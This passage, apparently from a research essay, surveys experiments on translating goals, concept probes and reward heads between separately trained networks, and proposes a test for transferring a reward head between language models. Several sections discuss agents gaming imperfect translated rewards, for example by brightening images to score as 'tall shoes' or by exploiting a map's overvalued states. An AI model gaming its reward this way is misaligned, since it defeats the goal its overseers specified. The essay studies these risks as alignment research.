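In LunarLander, the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. Under the usual gravity, unstitched agents scored 221 on a white background and 192 on a red one, while agents stitched with SAPS averaged between 8 and 52. With a controller trained for weaker gravity, the stitched agents scored −242 and −204, hardly better than the −276 and −271 they scored without a map.

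Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that LunarLander is sensitive to small mismatches between representations, because a slight error can push the spacecraft off course and cause a crash, which carries a large penalty. They also attribute the low averages mainly to a few very poor agents, but this explanation fits the figures less well. Under the usual gravity, the standard deviations were only 44 to 61, which suggests that most stitched agents scored far below the whole ones.

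In both games, matched frames had an average cosine similarity, the usual measure, of 0.92 to 0.99 after mapping, compared with 0.23 to 0.30 before. These values are high, but a cosine of 0.92 still allows an error about 39 per cent as long as the vector itself.

The effect of such an error depends on whether later steps shrink or amplify it. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing deviation from the right course by a and adds a new deviation ε. If a is 0.9, because the agent partly corrects its mistakes, the total never exceeds 10ε. If a is 1.1, the total reaches about 1,160ε after 50 steps, even though the map is just as accurate.

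The Atari results in *R3L* fit this account. Unstitched R3L agents nearly always won Pong, with average scores of 20 or 21 out of 21, while stitched agents averaged between −7 and 8. The stitched agents' scores had standard deviations of 17 to 20, so some still won easily and others lost badly. In Boxing, unstitched agents averaged between 88 and 95, and stitched agents between 11 and 66. Ricciardi and colleagues argue that Atari games demand precision because one small mistake can lose a game, whereas a driver can recover on the next stretch of road.

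This problem affects an agent that acts on a translated goal, because its errors affect the next state, but not a monitor that reads one state at a time. It arises even if the agent never searches for high scores, so it is separate from an optimising agent's tendency to select states that the map overvalues.

### Finding a human concept in two autoencoders

A controller is a large bundle of learned behaviour. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a forum study from a 2022 research programme, tried to locate a single concept in two models instead. Its formal setting resembles de Blanc's. Let l₁ and l₂ be the functions by which two models turn an observation o into an internal state, and let c₁ read the concept from the first model's state. The aim is to find a function c₂ such that

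c₁(l₁(o)) = c₂(l₂(o)) for every observation o

If l₂ is invertible, then c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))). This formula recovers the observation from the new model's state, passes it through the old model and reads the concept from the resulting state. The study calls invertibility a strong assumption, since it requires the new model to lose no information. The formula also runs the old model as part of the translation, as the unrestricted nonlinear maps described earlier could.

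*Translating between Latent Spaces* gives an example with a row of ten cells containing one red circle and two adjacent blue ones. One model stores the positions of the circles and the direction in which the blue pair is moving, so a state might be (2, 4, 1), where the final 1 means "right". The other model gives each cell a code from 0 to 5, and the same state becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0). The paper reads the direction from these codes by treating any 4 or 5 as right and any 2 or 3 as left. An affine probe also works here, because the codes always add up to 9 when the pair moves right and 5 when it moves left. A concept with its own coordinate in one model can therefore be spread over ten coordinates in another and still be easy to read.

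The neural experiment used a small and a large autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Both had 20 latent dimensions, but the small one typically used five and the large one ten. To find a direction for shoe height, the researchers simplified a picture of a shoe, made a copy with two white pixels added on top, and subtracted one encoding from the other.

In the small model, moving along this direction made shoes taller, at least over short distances, and it also roughly worked on an ordinary shoe. In the large model, a direction found the same way made shoes both taller and brighter. The researchers then found a direction for brightness and tried to remove its component from the height direction, but this didn't separate the two. This may be partly because the edit added white pixels, which also brighten the picture. Removing the component also assumes that the directions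 for separate concepts are perpendicular, which isn't necessarily true.

The study provides little evidence about whether a concept found in one network can be located in another, because the researchers repeated the pixel edit in each model instead of translating the small model's direction into the large one, and they judged the results by eye. The outcome is still a useful warning, because if a specification used the large model's direction to reward tall shoes, an agent could raise its score by making the shoes brighter.

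### Generating examples from the old model

Participants in an online discussion of AI alignment considered a way to find such counterparts without choosing examples by hand. If the old model can generate data, one could make it produce many examples of the concept, feed them to the new model, and see which parts respond. The method only requires that both models accept the same kind of input.

The objection was that this assumes the concept corresponds neatly to something like a single neuron. A new model might instead predict the world by simulating low-level physics. It would contain all the information about dogs, for example, but no single part of it would become active when a dog is present.

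The proposer replied that one could train a separate model to recognise the concept from the new network's whole state. The old model can supply unlimited training data, so the boundary could be as complicated as the available computation allowed. The critic then asked how anyone would know that the separate model had learned the right thing. The proposer suggested training it to agree with the old feature on the same data, then finding inputs where the two disagree and having people judge them.

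This answers the objection about single neurons, but the new probe still needs testing. The procedure amounts to training it to imitate the old probe, so the old model's mistakes carry over into the labels. The old model can also generate examples only of what it can represent, and those examples may share a coincidence, such as a bandage on every injured animal, that the new probe learns instead of injury. Searching for disagreements helps most when it includes real or constructed cases that the old model would be unlikely to produce.

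### Value neurons in related models

A different approach is to look for parts of a network that already represent something like reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's representation whether the model's answer would be correct. They then discarded the input coordinates that the small network weighted least. Fewer than 1 per cent of the coordinates were enough to preserve its accuracy, and they call these "value neurons".

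Setting the top 1 per cent of coordinates to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues also tested factual recall in one layer, where zeroing the top coordinates barely changed it.

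Xu and colleagues also compared two models that other researchers had trained from Qwen-2.5-7B with further reinforcement learning. In layers 2 to 4, the value neurons were in the same positions in both models more often than chance would predict. Xu and colleagues conclude that value neurons transfer between models derived from the same base.

This doesn't test a map between independent networks, because both models started from the same weights and so inherited the same coordinates. Position 1,517 in one corresponds to position 1,517 in the other unless training has rearranged them. In McCann's separately trained copies of Pythia, the coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation, so matching positions would mean little there. Xu and colleagues also warn that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that simply have large activations, which two descendants of one model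 could easily share. "Value" here means the model's predicted chance of answering correctly, not what it aims at.

### The nearest experiments with reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually so that training can favour the better ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes making one by replacing a language model's output layer with a single vector w, called the reward head. The score of an answer is w·h, where h is the final-layer representation of its last token. The head is mathematically a probe, so it should follow the transfer rule for probes that Sadeghi and Becker used.

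No published experiment seems to do this between independently trained language models, or to move a learned utility function between independent agents. Several experiments come close, but each leaves out a different part of the problem.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fits affine maps between the final representations of separate language models and passes the result to the receiver's frozen output layer or classifier. The classifier's decisions and confidence stayed largely the same, and some pairs of models could generate text this way. Maps from a stronger source into a weaker receiver worked much better than the reverse. This is encouraging because a goal written for an old model would usually have to work on the representations of a stronger successor, although none of the frozen components tested was a reward head.

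*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) does use reward models, though for images. A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise, while most reward models can score only finished pictures. The method, StitchVM, joins the early layers of a frozen diffusion model to the later layers of a reward model so that it can score unfinished ones:

1. For many pairs of layers, fit a linear map from the diffusion model's features of a noisy picture to the reward model's features of the clean one.
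2. Join the networks at the pair with the smallest error.
3. Fine-tune the stitching layer and the reward model's remaining layers until the score for the noisy picture matches the original model's score for the clean one.

In the reward model HPSv3, the researchers kept the language model and reward head unchanged and trained the visual part to reproduce the original visual features. In 85.5 per cent of cases, the original model chose the picture that people preferred. The figure for the stitched version was 84.9 per cent at a noise level of 0.25 and 75.7 per cent at 0.9, where little of the picture remains visible.

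The researchers also trained an image generator to maximise stitched rewards, a test that most work on maps lacks. With one training method, the generator scored 1.50 on ImageReward, a measure not used in its training, whether it trained on the stitched or the original rewards. Training took 85 GPU-hours with the stitched rewards and 192 with the originals. The generator showed no sign of exploiting errors in the stitch. However, the original reward model supervised the fine-tuning on every picture, so we can't tell from this result whether a generator would exploit errors in a map fitted without that supervision.

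Other methods avoid translating representations. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compares a small image generator's outputs before and after reinforcement learning and adds the difference to a larger generator's output at each step. All three models work on the same unfinished picture, so the reward doesn't depend on the larger model's internal representations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds a language model's internal states into a reward model, but through a trained connection that supplements the reward model's own features. Agents that learn a model of their environment can also reuse the encoder. *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes earlier work that froze an encoder and used it on new tasks, which needs no translation because the coordinates stay the same.

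### The missing experiment

A direct test would need two language models from different developers, A and B, and a reward head trained on A:

1. Fit the map from B's representations to A's on ordinary text, without preference labels or reward scores.
2. Use the map to move the head to B, and freeze it.
3. Measure how often the moved head prefers the better of two answers. Compare it with the original head on A and with a new head trained on B from the same preference data.
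4. Repeat the test on pairs of answers that differ only in something the reward is meant to detect, such as one false statement in an otherwise identical text.
5. Run the same procedure with an untrained copy of B, and with a map fitted on wrongly paired texts.
6. Train B to maximise the moved reward, and have people and the original reward model judge the results as training continues.

The choice of layer could determine whether the transfer works. Developers usually fine-tune the whole reward model along with its head, so A's final representation may contain distinctions that an ordinary language model doesn't make linearly readable. Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because a reward model and a language model don't produce the same outputs. A sensible first test would use a head trained on A's unmodified representations.

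A less demanding version could use the driving agents. PPO, the algorithm that trained the R3L agents, also learns an estimate of future reward for each state. A researcher could move this estimate through a SAPS map and check whether it ranks the new agent's states correctly, especially those just above and below the speed limit. A new agent could then learn to drive using only the moved estimate, and the researcher could use the game's real score to check whether it still pursues the original goal.
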